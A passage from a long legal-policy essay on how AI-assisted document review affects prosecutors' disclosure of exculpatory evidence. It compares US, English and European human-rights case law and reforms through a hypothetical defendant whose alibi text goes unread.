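Ignoring helpful evidence that an analyst has already read is the hardest of these to defend, because it does little to protect anyone's privacy and may lead to an innocent person's conviction. Searching everything is best for Dana but worse for her colleagues, whose private messages are on the same server. Restricting that search to evidence for the defence would reduce the intrusion, and TAR has made that more practical. But officers could still learn things about other people that they had no warrant to look for.

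The encounter rule is a compromise that gets weaker as software improves. An analyst who sorts a server by hand will open thousands of irrelevant emails and may notice the password request. An analyst who uses a precise classifier will open far fewer and so encounter less. Hartline and colleagues see this as part of a wider tension: the more accurately investigators collect only what they are looking for, the less exculpatory evidence they will have to disclose.

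### What English law requires

In English law, the duties begin with the investigation. The Code of Practice issued with the 1996 Act requires investigators to follow reasonable lines of inquiry. It defines relevant material broadly, as anything that appears to have some bearing on the offence, a person under investigation or the surrounding circumstances, unless it could not have any impact on the case. A disclosure officer then examines the material that investigators have kept, reveals it to the prosecutor and certifies having done so.

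In *R v Pearson* (2006), the Court of Appeal rejected the idea that prosecutors had to trawl through "every word or byte" of an enormous collection, and approved searching by sample or keyword. In *R v R* (2015), the judge Sir Brian Leveson said that "the prosecution is not required to do the impossible". Prosecutors could use appropriate samples and search terms, and their duties to record and list the material changed accordingly. The Attorney General's Guidelines, which tell investigators and lawyers how to apply the Act, also recognise that nobody can examine every item in a very large digital collection.

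#### The 2026 reforms

The Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026), the government's reply to the Fisher review, sets out plans for updating the code. In Recommendation 7, Fisher asked the government to confirm that people may use technology at three stages: when investigators look for relevant material, when the disclosure officer looks for items that may meet the disclosure test, and when the prosecutor reviews a large number of those items. Fisher also wanted the code to state that nobody has to review every item manually at the first two stages. The government agreed in July 2026.

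In its reply, the Home Office describes technology as an aid and not a substitute for legal duties or professional judgment. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody can apply professional judgment to Dana's text without opening it. People can apply judgment to the search by writing good instructions and testing what the software rejects, so Dana's protection depends on how well they do this. Eddison-Cook calls it "a serious step" to hand so much of the disclosure process to a system that people don't have to check manually. However, software may reduce the effect of an individual officer's bias, and the courts had already allowed prosecutors to leave documents unread after a keyword search.

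The government also accepted two related recommendations:

- Recommendation 6 was to make clear that the disclosure test is objective. The government will put this in the Attorney General's Guidelines. Police forces have had a short guide to applying the test since January 2026.
- Recommendation 9 was to allow "metadata schedules", which list unused items by details such as author, recipient, date and time instead of describing each one. These would work alongside ordinary descriptions and the listing of similar items in blocks.

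Under an objective test, Dana's text can qualify for disclosure even if nobody has read it. But an officer who missed it after a reasonable search may have done nothing wrong. Under the English rules, both can be true. US courts have not yet decided whether the same holds under *Brady*.

The government had not finalised the amendments to the code by 4 August 2026. Eddison-Cook predicted on that date that lawyers would encounter AI tools in live cases well before the amendments were final. Until the changes take effect, prosecutors who leave items unread have to rely on the Court of Appeal's decisions and the Guidelines.

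### The same unread message in both countries

Suppose police have seized a drive containing a backup of Dana's phone. The text that supports her alibi is on it, and no person has read it.

| What happens next | United States | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Dana tells police that she was at a school play | The *Brooks* approach favours a quick search, but there is no settled constitutional duty to make one | Her alibi would normally be a reasonable line of inquiry, so officers should check her messages from that time |
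| Nobody mentions the play before trial | Courts have not decided whether keeping the text counts as suppression | Officers can comply with the law without finding the text, if their search was reasonable |
| An officer reads the text before trial and sees its importance | Prosecutors must disclose it if it is material | Prosecutors must disclose it because it might assist the defence |
| The text comes to light after a conviction | Dana must prove that it was favourable, suppressed and material | Dana must persuade an appeal court that her conviction is unsafe |

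The countries differ most when Dana gives details of an alibi. In England, the police then have to look into it, and if they don't, the investigation has failed even if nobody ever reads the text. In the United States, Chen explains, gathering evidence on the defendant's behalf is the defence lawyer's job. Dana's lawyer would have to argue that searching a drive the government already holds is different from investigating for her.

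The English approach depends heavily on what the defendant says and when. Under Fisher's recommendation, the defence may object to how prosecutors have used technology, but it should do so as early as possible and link the objection to its formal statement of the defence case. This works for an alibi, since Dana knows where she was, but less well for the password request, because she may not know that her colleague sent it.

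A metadata schedule could help with Dana's alibi even if no officer reads her text to her brother. It might show only that she sent it at the minute when someone used her account to approve the invoice, but her lawyer would know why that time mattered. An ordinary schedule that listed the backup as "family messages" would not show the time. But investigators list only the unused material they consider relevant, so if the software has classified the text as irrelevant and nobody has checked, the entry that would have led her lawyer to it may never appear.

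## Who has to show that the search was good enough?

In US civil cases, the side that receives the documents usually has to show that the search was inadequate, often without seeing what the software rejected. Criminal defendants are in much the same position but have more to lose. The British government agrees in principle that English prosecutors should explain more about their software, but it has not committed to binding rules.

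An argument about whether a search was good enough can involve three separate burdens:

- Explaining the method, including the software, the search terms, the labels or instructions, and the stopping rule.
- Producing evidence of recall, such as the results of a blind sample.
- Persuading a court that the search failed.

A court can require one side to explain its search method while the other side must prove that the search failed, without requiring anyone to estimate recall. A US judge did roughly this in 2026 in a case about LLM review.

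### *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

Subscribers to LinkedIn's paid service accuse the company of monopolising professional networking and overcharging them. LinkedIn planned to run 25 search strings over the files of 19 people, then use Relativity's LLM tool to make the final decision on the relevance of each of the 204,444 remaining documents. People would check samples from each category of result.

The subscribers asked that LinkedIn drop the search strings and run the tool over everything in the 19 people's files. They also asked for its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking the results. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all of these requests on 30 June 2026.

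LinkedIn had to explain very little and did not have to hand over any evidence of recall. An earlier order in the case required each side to disclose whether it would use TAR to filter out irrelevant documents, and Beeler accepted the LLM tool as "a form of Technology Assisted Review". In *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026) explain that the subscribers had to identify a "specific deficiency" in what they received, and that the size of the collection did not count as one.

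That test is close to circular. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* points out that only the producing party has the data needed to measure elusion. The subscribers would have to find evidence of missing documents before they could see the figures that might show whether documents were missing. LinkedIn was already sampling the results, so calculating the figures would probably have taken little extra work. The better argument for refusing is that each figure can start a new dispute about labels and sample sizes, which would distract from the competition issues in the case.

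The ruling is narrower than some of the commentary suggests. It doesn't bind other courts, and the subscribers never challenged LinkedIn's plan to let an LLM make the final decisions. They also hadn't argued that any of the 25 search strings was too narrow. Beeler told the two sides to discuss the strings within 21 days and let them return to court if they couldn't agree. DLA Piper (2026), the law firm where the retired judge Andrew Peck now works, sees the ruling as a sign that courts may treat generative AI as the next version of the tools they have approved for over a decade.

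Parties can agree to much more. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) contrasts *Schulte* with *James v. Cerebras Systems*, from the same federal district a week earlier. In *Cerebras*, the two sides agreed to share their prompts, validation results and elusion rates. If either side wanted to use search terms before the LLM, it had to say so, compare the results with and without them, and let the other side sample the documents the terms excluded. Minerva26 sees a conflict between the two cases over whether LLM review is a kind of TAR. But the parties in *Cerebras* had settled the terms, so the judge had no dispute to decide.

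### How US courts came to trust the producing party

Judge Peck decided the three best-known early cases. A Kansas court later added a warning about cost.

| Case | What the parties wanted | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012) | Both sides accepted TAR for about 3 million emails in a sex discrimination case, but disagreed about how to use it | Approved the employer's plan to train the software in seven rounds, read 2,399 randomly chosen rejected documents, and show the other side what it had read, except privileged documents |
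| *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) | Both sides agreed to use TAR | Approved their protocol, leaving open how much of its training set a party must reveal |
| *Hyles v. New York City* (2016) | An employee suing the city wanted it to use TAR instead of keywords | Refused to make the city use TAR, although Peck thought it was the better method |
| *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems* (2020) | A former chief executive wanted his old company to use TAR on more of its email, after earlier searches had found little | Made him pay the company's TAR expenses, which came to about $754,000 with related legal fees |

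In *Da Silva Moore*, the employer had offered to show its rejected documents, and Peck said this openness made the plan easier to approve. In *Rio Tinto*, he suggested that a party could check a review without seeing the training set, by estimating recall at the end, looking for gaps in what it had received and sampling the rejected documents. The 2025 insulin-pricing ruling went further and ordered the Broiler Chicken method. Courts can demand evidence of recall, but *Schulte* shows that a party can't count on getting it.

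*Hyles* gives the usual reason for deference, which is that the party holding the documents knows best how to search them. That party also pays for most of the work, and its lawyers must certify that they made a reasonable inquiry. If the other side could choose the method, it could run up the bill without paying it. The Kansas court dealt with that problem in *Lawson* by making the person who wanted the extra search pay for it.

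A party can know the documents best and still have no reason to find the damaging ones. *Classification Protocols with Minimal Disclosure* (Dong, Hartline and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) cites earlier work by Gelbach and Kobayashi on this conflict, in which a legal team has to do careful work that benefits its opponent. Hartline and colleagues cite a paper by Neel Guha, Peter Henderson and Diego Zambrano that describes at least six ways lawyers could manipulate review software to hide damaging documents while appearing to comply. This list doesn't show how often lawyers cheat, but a rule that requires little evidence makes cheating hard to detect.

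#### Is there a pass mark for recall?

No fixed recall figure has become a legal standard in the United States, and the 70% to 80% range in *Broiler Chicken* was only a guide. Courts ask whether the search was reasonable and proportionate, and Peck warned in *Rio Tinto* against holding TAR to a higher standard than keyword searches or human review.

A pass mark for recall would be easy to misuse. In the Verizon study, one team's recall was 77% or 49%, depending on whose labels counted as correct. A party that needed to reach 75% would have a strong incentive to choose who labelled the sample.

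At a mock hearing during the Legalweek conference in March 2026, the judge accepted an LLM review because of its recall and precision figures. Cameron, in *Comment*, argued that this reliance on familiar statistics was the problem. He is right that a good score doesn't show whether the missed documents matter. The subscribers in *Schulte* lacked even a score to question.

### English civil courts

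In English civil procedure, the parties give more of the explanation at the start. In *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property* (2016), the first English judgment to approve technology-assisted review, the two sides had agreed to use it on about 3.1 million documents. Master Matthews found no evidence that it would be less accurate than human review and expected it to cost much less.

In the Business and Property Courts, which handle large commercial disputes, the parties now complete a joint Disclosure Review Document that describes how they will search. If they have more than 50,000 documents to review and don't plan to use TAR, they should explain why. Each party later signs a certificate about its disclosure. It must also hand over documents it knows are harmful to its own case, but this duty doesn't cover documents that nobody has read.

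The rules don't set a recall target. In the Disclosure Review Working Group's survey, some users wanted clearer guidance on what validation the courts expect and how parties should explain their use of AI. The reform ideas include deciding whether AI counts as technology-assisted review (TAR) and specifying what parties should disclose about their prompts. The group hopes to consult on its proposals in late 2026 or early 2027.

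The survey also suggests that explaining a search can be expensive. Of the respondents, 67% said that disclosure had taken up a larger share of case costs since the reforms that introduced this system. They most often blamed the procedural work, including the Disclosure Review Document. Parties were spending heavily on negotiating a search before they knew what was in the collection. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentage may not represent all users, but anyone planning to make prosecutors write similar documents should take the complaint seriously.

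English courts have also been cautious about LLMs. In *Gormsen v Meta* (December 2025), the Competition Appeal Tribunal declined to require or forbid AI-assisted review. According to ComplexDiscovery, the tribunal did not consider the technology experimental or generally unsuitable, provided it supported human review and had rigorous checks. But it doubted whether LLM tools could cope with a case that complex. The tribunal accepted AI as an assistant to human reviewers, whereas LinkedIn's tool was to make the final decision.

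### Why a defendant is worse off

In the United States, a convicted defendant can't easily prove that evidence was suppressed or material if nobody has read the set that contains it. A civil litigant may face a similar problem but usually has more means of addressing it.

ComplexDiscovery suggests that parties look for a specific deficiency by comparing what they receive with other sources and noting missing people or gaps in email threads. Companies in a contract dispute can often do this with their own copies of the emails they exchanged. Dana may have lost access to both her phone and her work account, which would make the comparison harder.

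She might still get lucky if her brother has kept her text about the costume, because her lawyer could then show that the police have it too and that their search missed it. She would have the alibi and good grounds for asking how the search had worked. She can't get the email about her password this way, because the other people who have it are the colleague who may have framed her and the IT staff, who have no reason to think it matters.

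The usual arguments for deference are also weaker in a criminal case. Prosecutors know what they have seized, but the defendant knows more about what would help the defence. Cost-shifting as in *Lawson* would be unfair, because a defendant did not choose to be prosecuted and may have no money.

#### Why prosecutors can't simply share a sample

A sample of rejected documents could include witness statements that US prosecutors may lawfully withhold, material that identifies an informant, or private messages from uninvolved colleagues. In England, investigators list sensitive unused material on a separate schedule that the defence does not receive.

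A confidentiality order would limit who could see the sample, but some risk would remain if a defence lawyer learned an informant's name. A judge or independent lawyer could read the sample instead. That protects the people in the documents, but someone who doesn't know Dana's defence may not realise that the text about the costume is relevant.

### Proving that nothing is missing while showing very little

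Dong and colleagues designed a protocol to reduce how many irrelevant documents one side has to show the other. They wrote about civil litigation, but with the prosecution as the side that holds the documents, it would go like this:

1. The prosecution gives all the documents to a trusted third party, such as a court-appointed body.
2. It lists the documents that it thinks help the defence. The third party provisionally treats all the others as negative.
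3. If no straight-line boundary can separate the two groups, the third party sends everything to the defence. Otherwise, it identifies the "critical" documents.
4. It sends the listed and critical documents to the defence, which labels them. A court settles any disagreement with the prosecution's labels.
5. The third party then sends the defence any other document that could still be positive under some boundary that fits the settled labels.

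A negative document is critical if its label would remain uncertain even if everyone knew the labels of all the other documents. The only way to prove such a document is negative is to show it to the defence.

Suppose eight documents lie along a ruler, at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 centimetres, and only those at 7, 8 and 9 help the defence. The boundary between the two groups is a single cut across the ruler. If the prosecution lists the right three, the only critical document is the one at 5. Once the defence confirms that this document doesn't help, the cut must fall between 5 and 7, so the documents at 1 to 4 can't help either. The defence then has proof that it hasn't missed anything, after seeing just one irrelevant document.

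Now suppose the prosecution leaves document 7 off its list. The third party treats it as negative and finds that it is critical, so the defence sees it and labels it as helpful. No confirmed negative document now limits where the cut can go, so the third party must release all eight documents. The prosecution would have revealed less by giving an accurate list. The protocol works the same way whether the prosecution hid the document or overlooked it.

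Dong and colleagues prove that the defence receives every positive document when a straight boundary fits the correct labels. No protocol with that guarantee could show the defence fewer negative documents if the prosecution labels everything accurately. They extend the result to some more flexible classifiers.

#### Would it find Dana's alibi?

The guarantee depends on all the exculpatory documents lying on one side of a boundary. Suppose the document at 1 centimetre is Dana's text, and the prosecution lists only 7, 8 and 9. Document 5 is still the only critical one. The defence confirms that it is negative, the protocol ends, and nobody on the defence side sees the text. If the prosecution had recognised the text and listed it, no single cut would have fitted the labels, and the third party would have sent the defence everything, so in this example missing the text lets the prosecution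 disclose less.

Adding dimensions makes it easier to fit a boundary around scattered documents but also tends to make more documents critical. If 2,000 documents differ from one another in enough independent ways, some boundary will fit any set of labels. Every negative document is then critical, so the defence sees all 2,000.

A million documents are too many to label by hand, so Dong and colleagues also describe a version that begins with a sample. The two sides run the protocol on the sample, the requesting side chooses a classifier that fits the resulting labels, and the third party applies it to the whole collection. In Dana's case, a random sample small enough to label by hand would probably contain no exculpatory documents, so the classifier would have no examples of them to learn from.

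The critical documents, which could include a witness's earlier statement, may also be the ones a prosecutor has most reason to withhold, because they tend to lie near the boundary. The protocol is therefore promising for verifying a search for well-defined documents, such as all emails about one supplier, but it doesn't yet provide a way to check for unknown evidence of innocence. *Error-Tolerant E-Discovery Protocols*, a 2024 follow-up cited by Hartline and colleagues, relaxes the original requirements.

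### What Fisher proposed for English prosecutors

In England, prosecutors can already describe their approach in a disclosure management document, which Crown Prosecution Service guidance requires in its Crown Court cases. In the Home Office review, Fisher proposed that these documents include much more detail about software. He said the Post Office Horizon scandal, in which courts convicted sub-postmasters using data from a faulty accounting system, had damaged trust and showed why prosecutors had to be open about technology.

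The government gave these answers in July 2026:

| Recommendation | Fisher's proposal | Government's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A working group of investigators, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges should consider the available tools and how to measure their accuracy, security and value for money | Agreed, with changes. One forum will have an operational group for agencies and a wider group that includes the defence and judges |
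| 2 | All agencies should have a shared protocol on the ethical use of AI to analyse and disclose material | Agreed. The protocol will cover testing, record-keeping and human oversight |
| 23 | Prosecutors should give the defence the disclosure management document at least seven days before the first Crown Court hearing, if they expect a not-guilty plea | No commitment yet. The government favours a pilot, once it has decided on wider court reforms |
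| 24 | The document should describe the technology and how prosecutors checked its quality, and an officer should certify that staff had configured and operated it properly | Accepted in principle, but the government prefers organisation-wide assurance to certification by an individual |
| 30 to 34 | Judges should be able to put complex cases into an "intensive disclosure regime" | The government will explore a pilot |

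In the intensive regime, prosecutors would have to give the court full details of how they had configured any advanced software, and the judge could ask for more. The defence would respond in writing, setting out the issues for trial, any objections to the search methods and any other material it wanted prosecutors to review. About four weeks after that response and the defence's statement of its case, the judge would hold a hearing to settle disagreements. At the hearing, the judge would also decide what information the defence should receive about the software, and possibly whether the defence could use it.

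If this happened early enough, Dana's lawyer might learn that reviewers had trained the classifier only on documents about invoices, and could ask for a separate search before the trial. At present, a defence lawyer may not know enough about the software to make that request.

Fisher's plan deals mainly with explaining the method. The working group would consider how to measure accuracy in general, but none of these recommendations expressly requires prosecutors to report recall in a particular case. A judge seeking more detail could ask for that figure. The defence would still have to explain what was wrong with the search.

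Some of the government's caution is reasonable. In its reply, the Home Office warns that a fixed deadline could lead prosecutors to produce worse documents, which fits the complaints about front-loaded work in the civil courts. Fisher tried to allow for this by accepting an incomplete first version, as long as it described the types of material, the approach to analysis and the software. A pilot is a sensible way to find out whether such a version is useful or just more paperwork.

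#### Should one person have to sign?

The government's preference for organisation-wide assurance is harder to defend if it replaces evidence about the particular case. Testing a product and training an agency's staff won't show which labels a reviewer used in Dana's case or when the team stopped reading.

Some staff at the Serious Fraud Office did not know about its written guidance on the punctuation rule. An organisation-wide check might have found the guidance and concluded that the system was safe to use. But someone who had to certify the searches in the G4S case would at least have had a reason to ask whether the team had followed the guidance.

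Operational bodies told the government that they were concerned about personal certification. An ordinary officer can't vouch for how a commercial product works internally, and signing can become a formality. Fisher had partly addressed the lack of expertise by suggesting that a chief technology officer or senior disclosure officer could sign. The record supporting the signature matters more than the signature itself, and an agency could take responsibility for the software while each case team kept a record of its settings, labels or instructions, stopping rule and test results.

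Eddison-Cook thinks recommendations 23 and 24 will probably lead to disclosure appeals because they remain unresolved. He asks what a defence team can request, and from whom, if it suspects that the prosecution's AI missed something. The planned protocol may answer this, but the government has so far set out only what it should cover.

### Comparing the possible rules

Courts and governments could divide the three burdens in several ways. Under every rule below, Dana suffers the consequences if nobody detects a miss, but the rules differ in how likely they are to reveal one before her trial.

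| Rule | Who holds information about the search | Who pays for the check | What might reveal a miss in Dana's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference to the prosecution | The prosecution | The defence, if it can afford a challenge | A copy of the missing message from another source |
| Duty to document the search | The prosecution and, if it receives the record, the defence | Mainly the prosecution | A record showing that nobody looked for an alibi |
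| Burden on the prosecution to justify the search | The prosecution, the judge and the defence | The prosecution | Failure to show that it ran a suitable search |
| Independent audit | The auditor, who reports to the court or both sides | Probably the public | A blind sample, a planted message or a missing file |
| Accreditation | The agency and the accrediting body | The agency | A test in which the software fails to unpack a mailbox |

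A duty to document the search is the easiest improvement on deference, because the review software can save much of the record automatically and the team needs most of the rest anyway. Sharing the record may be harder if the instructions reveal sensitive lines of inquiry. The record also does little for a defendant whose lawyer doesn't have the time or knowledge to use it. Eddison-Cook notes that legal aid firms may lack the technology, the expertise or the money to pay for them.

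Putting the burden on the prosecution would help more, because Dana wouldn't have to find the missing message first. Unlike strict liability, it would take effect before trial, when a judge can order another search. But a careful prosecutor must be able to meet the burden, and no practical random sample could prove that the search had found all 20 exculpatory documents. A requirement to show 80% overall recall would be too weak, because the prosecution could meet it even after missing all 20.

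A judge could instead ask the prosecution to show that it had:

- accounted for every file between seizure and review;
- looked separately for evidence that helped the defence;
- checked any alibi or other suspect that the defence had named;
- tested a blind sample of both the rejected and the unread documents.

The last check would take little time compared with the review itself. Reading 3,000 documents at one a minute would take 50 hours, against about 1,670 hours for the 100,000 documents that people read in Dana's case. That would be excessive for a short case involving one phone, but it is much easier to justify when software has left 900,000 documents unread.

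#### Who could check the prosecution's work?

Eddison-Cook considers three sources of independent scrutiny. A statutory regulator would be independent, but might be slow and concentrate on box-ticking. Specialist companies could provide expertise quickly, although they might also sell review tools to the agencies they were checking. The third is a single expert, chosen by both sides, who would tell the court how prosecutors had used the software and whether that use was appropriate.

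The joint expert seems best suited to a disputed case. Eddison-Cook doubts that one could cope with cases involving millions of documents, and worries about the cost to the public. But he doesn't expect the expert to review all the evidence again. Checking the settings, the file counts and a sample takes far less time than reading the collection, so the number of disputed cases may matter more than the number of documents in each. Dana's lawyer would still need to tell the expert what to look for.

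Accreditation applies at an earlier stage. Since 2023, organisations that extract, process or analyse data from digital devices as a forensic activity have had to follow the Forensic Science Regulator's code. Houssemayne du Boulay writes that they show that they comply through external accreditation to an international standard. He adds that dozens of police forces and other bodies have this accreditation but the Serious Fraud Office does not, and he thinks it should.

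He has a strong case, given the container files that the office failed to process. A laboratory that regularly tested its system with a mailbox whose contents it knew would have a good chance of noticing that nothing came out. The government says it will apply accreditation to digital forensics in a "proportionate and deliverable way", which leaves room for exceptions. But accreditation can't replace a check on the individual review. Even if an accredited laboratory extracted every message from Dana's phone correctly, a reviewer could still tell the software to look only for invoices.

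## Can the defence find what the prosecution missed?

The defence sometimes can, because it knows things the prosecution doesn't. If prosecutors give Dana's lawyer the whole collection in searchable form, and Dana remembers the school play, the lawyer could find the text about the costume within an hour. But most US courts treat a large handover as compliance with *Brady*, so if her lawyer misses the text, Dana will struggle to hold anyone responsible.

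In open-file disclosure, which critics call a document dump, prosecutors give the defence the whole case file. Hartline and colleagues report that the Justice Department's manual tells prosecutors to consider it for large amounts of evidence from third parties, in case a well-intentioned review misses something.

### When courts accept a document dump

Prosecutors gave Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, access to several hundred million pages but never pointed him to a single exculpatory document among them. He argued that reading the file would have taken scores of lawyers several years. In *USA v. Jeffrey Skilling* (2009), the Fifth Circuit found no *Brady* violation. The file was electronic and searchable, and prosecutors had supplied indexes and a set of "hot documents" that they thought important to their case or potentially relevant to his defence. The court also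 found that prosecutors were "in no better position" than Skilling to find anything exculpatory.

The hot documents were of limited help to the defence. According to Chen, they ran to 300,000 pages, which would take one person nearly three years of full-time reading at a page a minute. In *United States v. Causey* (2005), an earlier ruling in the same prosecution, the government described them as a "rough cut" of the central evidence for both sides.

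In the Sixth Circuit case *USA v. Harriet Warshak* (2010), prosecutors gave the defendants, who ran a herbal supplement company, 17 million electronic pages and about 506,000 paper pages. The defendants complained that prosecutors might as well have pointed them to the Earth's oceans. The court held that prosecutors did not have to sift the material for them. Most of it came from the defendants' own computers, nearly all of which had stayed at the company. A defence expert had searched the files quickly with ordinary review software, and the defence lawyers outnumbered the prosecutors.

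A third ruling, *United States v. Ohle* (2011), concerned tax fraud. Federal Tax Crimes' *The Mass Document Dump and the Prosecutors' Brady Obligations* (2011), a post on a lawyer's blog, reproduces much of Judge Jed Rakoff's reasoning. The defence had several million pages in nine databases, which it had to search separately. Rakoff noted that both sides had equal access, and that the defence would be more motivated to find exculpatory evidence and would know best what it might look like.

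After the trial, the *Ohle* prosecutors admitted that they had left about 110 boxes of documents out of databases they had believed were complete. Rakoff found no *Brady* violation there either. But searching those databases could not have turned up anything in the boxes, just as no search could have found the files that the SFO's system failed to unpack.

Courts do make exceptions. The Fifth Circuit said that prosecutors may not use a huge file to hide evidence they know is exculpatory, and that padding a file or making it unduly hard to use might also violate *Brady*. A defendant can rarely prove such intent, but Chen cites an unusually clear case in which prosecutors emailed each other about plans to "bury" a document.

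These rulings also bear on documents that prosecutors do not disclose. Hartline and colleagues reason that if handing over an unread exculpatory document satisfies *Brady*, withholding it should count as suppressing it. They concede that a court could instead read the same cases as holding that prosecutors never have to search every file.

### When courts ask for more

Prosecutors alleged that staff at the tomato-processing company run by Frederick Scott Salyer had bribed customers' purchasing managers. In *United States v. Salyer* (2010), Magistrate Judge Gregory Hollows gave the government 21 days to identify what a reasonable prosecutor would see as exculpatory or impeaching, including items it had already handed over. He wrote that, at some point, disclosure "requires 'identification' as well". He also ruled that prosecutors could not escape their duties by choosing not to review what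 they had seized.

Hollows accepted that prosecutors don't normally have to do this. According to K&L Gates' *United States v. Salyer* (2010), he made an exception because the volume of evidence was large, Salyer was in jail awaiting trial, and his defence team was small. Salyer also had no company helping him find documents, and there was no parallel civil lawsuit in which other lawyers were looking for them.

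In *United States v. Blankenship* (2015), the defendant, a former coal company chief executive, had more than four million pages in a searchable, indexed database. Chen reports that the judge still ordered prosecutors to point out any *Brady* material they knew about. The judge thought they were far better placed to find it because they knew which evidence and witnesses they would use at trial. Courts made similar orders in cases involving 600,000 documents and 3.5 million pages.

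Chen mainly criticises such orders for covering only evidence that prosecutors already know is favourable. An order like the one in *Blankenship* would not require anyone to open Dana's text. Hollows went further by refusing to excuse unreviewed material, but a prosecutor who had never heard of the school play could read the text and reasonably leave it off the list.

Even so, the *Salyer* order helped. K&L Gates' *Court Declines to Compel Government to Contribute to Creation of Database* (2011) reports that the defence later admitted that the government's review had produced a "treasure trove" of usable information. This is only one case, but it suggests that a defence team with the same files would not have found the same things by itself.

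### Are the two sides equally able to search?

The courts in *Skilling*, *Warshak* and *Ohle* all relied on the defence being able to search roughly as well as the prosecution. That may have been fair to those defendants. Another New York judge, in *United States v. Rubin/Chambers* (2011), declined to follow *Salyer* partly because the defendants in front of him had searchable files and help from a company. K&L Gates' *Prosecution Not Required to Re-Produce Voluminous ESI in Categorized Batches* (2011) adds that there were several defendants and a civil case was under way. Dana is an employee without access to her work account, and nobody else is searching for her.

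By 2011, Salyer's lawyers had one to two terabytes of evidence in several formats and too few people to review it. The court also thought they had probably been behind on the technology. Salyer was their only source of knowledge about the company, but he needed permission to travel to the documents and had a daily curfew.

The judge suggested that the government consider a shared database in cases of that size, but found no authority to make the government contribute to the cost. Salyer could apply for public money if he couldn't afford the work, but he would have to show, with real examples from documents already reviewed, that his defence would be substantially impaired without the database. A defendant who needs the money to start searching may not have those examples.

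Time is an even tighter limit for most defence lawyers. RAND's 2023 *National Public Defense Workload Study* recommends an average of 99 hours for a serious felony other than a murder or sex offence. A lawyer who spent all 99 hours reading Dana's documents at one a minute would get through 5,940 of them, or about 0.6% of the collection. Many defence lawyers in the Texas study never opened the evidence they had received, which is unsurprising given such limits on their time.

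Access alone may not change much. Ben Grunwald's *The Fragile Promise of Open-File Discovery* (2017) examined open-file laws in North Carolina and Texas and found little evidence that they had transformed how cases ended. Open files could still save some defendants without a visible effect on overall outcomes, since exposing a missed alibi in one case out of several hundred would hardly change the average sentence or the number of guilty pleas.

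As Chen argues, prosecutors can miss a good deal of incriminating evidence and still prove their case, whereas exculpatory evidence is rarely repeated elsewhere in the collection. If each side finds 80% of the evidence that would help it, the missing 20% will usually hurt the defendant more than the prosecution.

#### What AI tools could change

A defence lawyer could write some instructions for an LLM review tool better than a prosecutor could. Dana's lawyer might ask for any sign of where she was that afternoon, or of who else could have used her account. Suppose the tool selected 1% of the million documents. Reading those 10,000 documents would take about 167 hours, more than the 99 hours that RAND recommends. If the lawyer began with the 20,000 messages from Dana's phone, the tool would select 200 at the same rate, and reading them would take a little over three hours.

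The 1% rate is a guess, and at the rates in the Redgrave study, the reading list would be about 180,000 documents. The main recall tests involved specialists or civil reviewers, so they don't show how well a public defender with dozens of other cases would do. Turner's survey suggests that lawyers on both sides are still using AI cautiously.

Hartline and colleagues expect the law to depend partly on who has the better tools. If prosecutors' software is consistently better, courts might make them do more of the searching, while equally good tools on both sides would strengthen the case for document dumps. But good software doesn't supply the facts that make a document meaningful, and for Dana's three messages the two sides hold different facts:

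| Message | What the prosecution knows | What the defence knows | Who is better placed to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the costume | When someone approved the invoice | Where Dana was at that time | The defence |
| Request for Dana's password | How someone used her account | That Dana says she did not approve the invoice | Probably the defence, if it has time to look |
| Finance director's email | What he told the police | Possibly nothing about his statement until he testifies | The prosecution |

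Rakoff's argument works well for the alibi, but the *Blankenship* judge's argument works better for the finance director's email, because Dana's lawyer could read the email months before the trial without knowing that it contradicted anything. Dana would therefore do best with both a searchable copy of the collection and a duty on prosecutors to check it for evidence against their own witnesses.

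### What the European Court of Human Rights requires

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles defendants to adequate time and facilities to prepare their defence. In *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights considered how this right applies when prosecutors use software to narrow a huge collection of evidence. The case involved four men convicted over transactions made at Kaupþing, one of Iceland's largest banks, shortly before it collapsed in 2008.

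Investigators ran three keyword searches in a review program called Clearwell. These produced folders of 8,956, 54,468 and 712,378 documents. The investigators then searched within the folders, read some of the documents and marked those they considered relevant.

The defendants received copies of the documents marked relevant, and a list that included those the prosecution did not plan to use. They could also consult their own emails and recordings of their own tapped phone calls. In January 2013 the prosecutor told them they could not have access to the three folders or to everything investigators had seized. They asked for a list of the folders' contents, or at least of the documents that matched 15 search terms. An Icelandic court refused because the law did not require prosecutors to create new documents for the defence.

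Iceland's Supreme Court later said that the men had been free to look at the collections on police premises, which is hard to reconcile with what the prosecutor had told them. According to Lexploria, a legal research service, they complained in Strasbourg that they had no say in the electronic sifting and that nobody had reviewed the prosecution's "cherry-picking".

The European Court reasoned that prosecutors had no advantage over the defence with the full collection, because they did not know what was in it. It still described giving the defence a chance to help set the criteria for relevance as an important safeguard. It considered the Clearwell folders closer to evidence that prosecutors had looked at and withheld, and said that refusing further searches of them could in principle make a trial unfair. But the men had not formally asked a court for access to the full collection or for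 further searches, and had not identified an issue that more searching might clarify. The Court found no violation on this point.

The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result seven weeks later in *Rook v. Germany* (2019), which concerned a retail executive convicted of taking bribes. Investigators had collected about 14 million electronic files and 45,000 phone calls. The Court held that the executive's lawyers did not need an opportunity to read and listen to every item, as long as they had enough time and access to pick out what they considered relevant.

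The European Court reached the opposite conclusion in a later case, *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). Turkish courts had convicted a teacher largely because of data suggesting that he had used a messaging app called ByLock. The European Court found the trial unfair, partly because the Turkish courts had withheld the raw data without adequately explaining why and had not offered him another effective way to challenge the evidence.

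Under these rulings, a defendant should propose specific searches early and ask a court to order them. If Dana's case were in Europe, a request for all messages from the hour of the approval would be much stronger than a complaint that the collection was too large. The prosecution could run that search without giving her lawyer the other 999,000 or so documents, which matters when the law or other people's rights prevent it from handing over everything.

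### What prosecutors can't simply hand over

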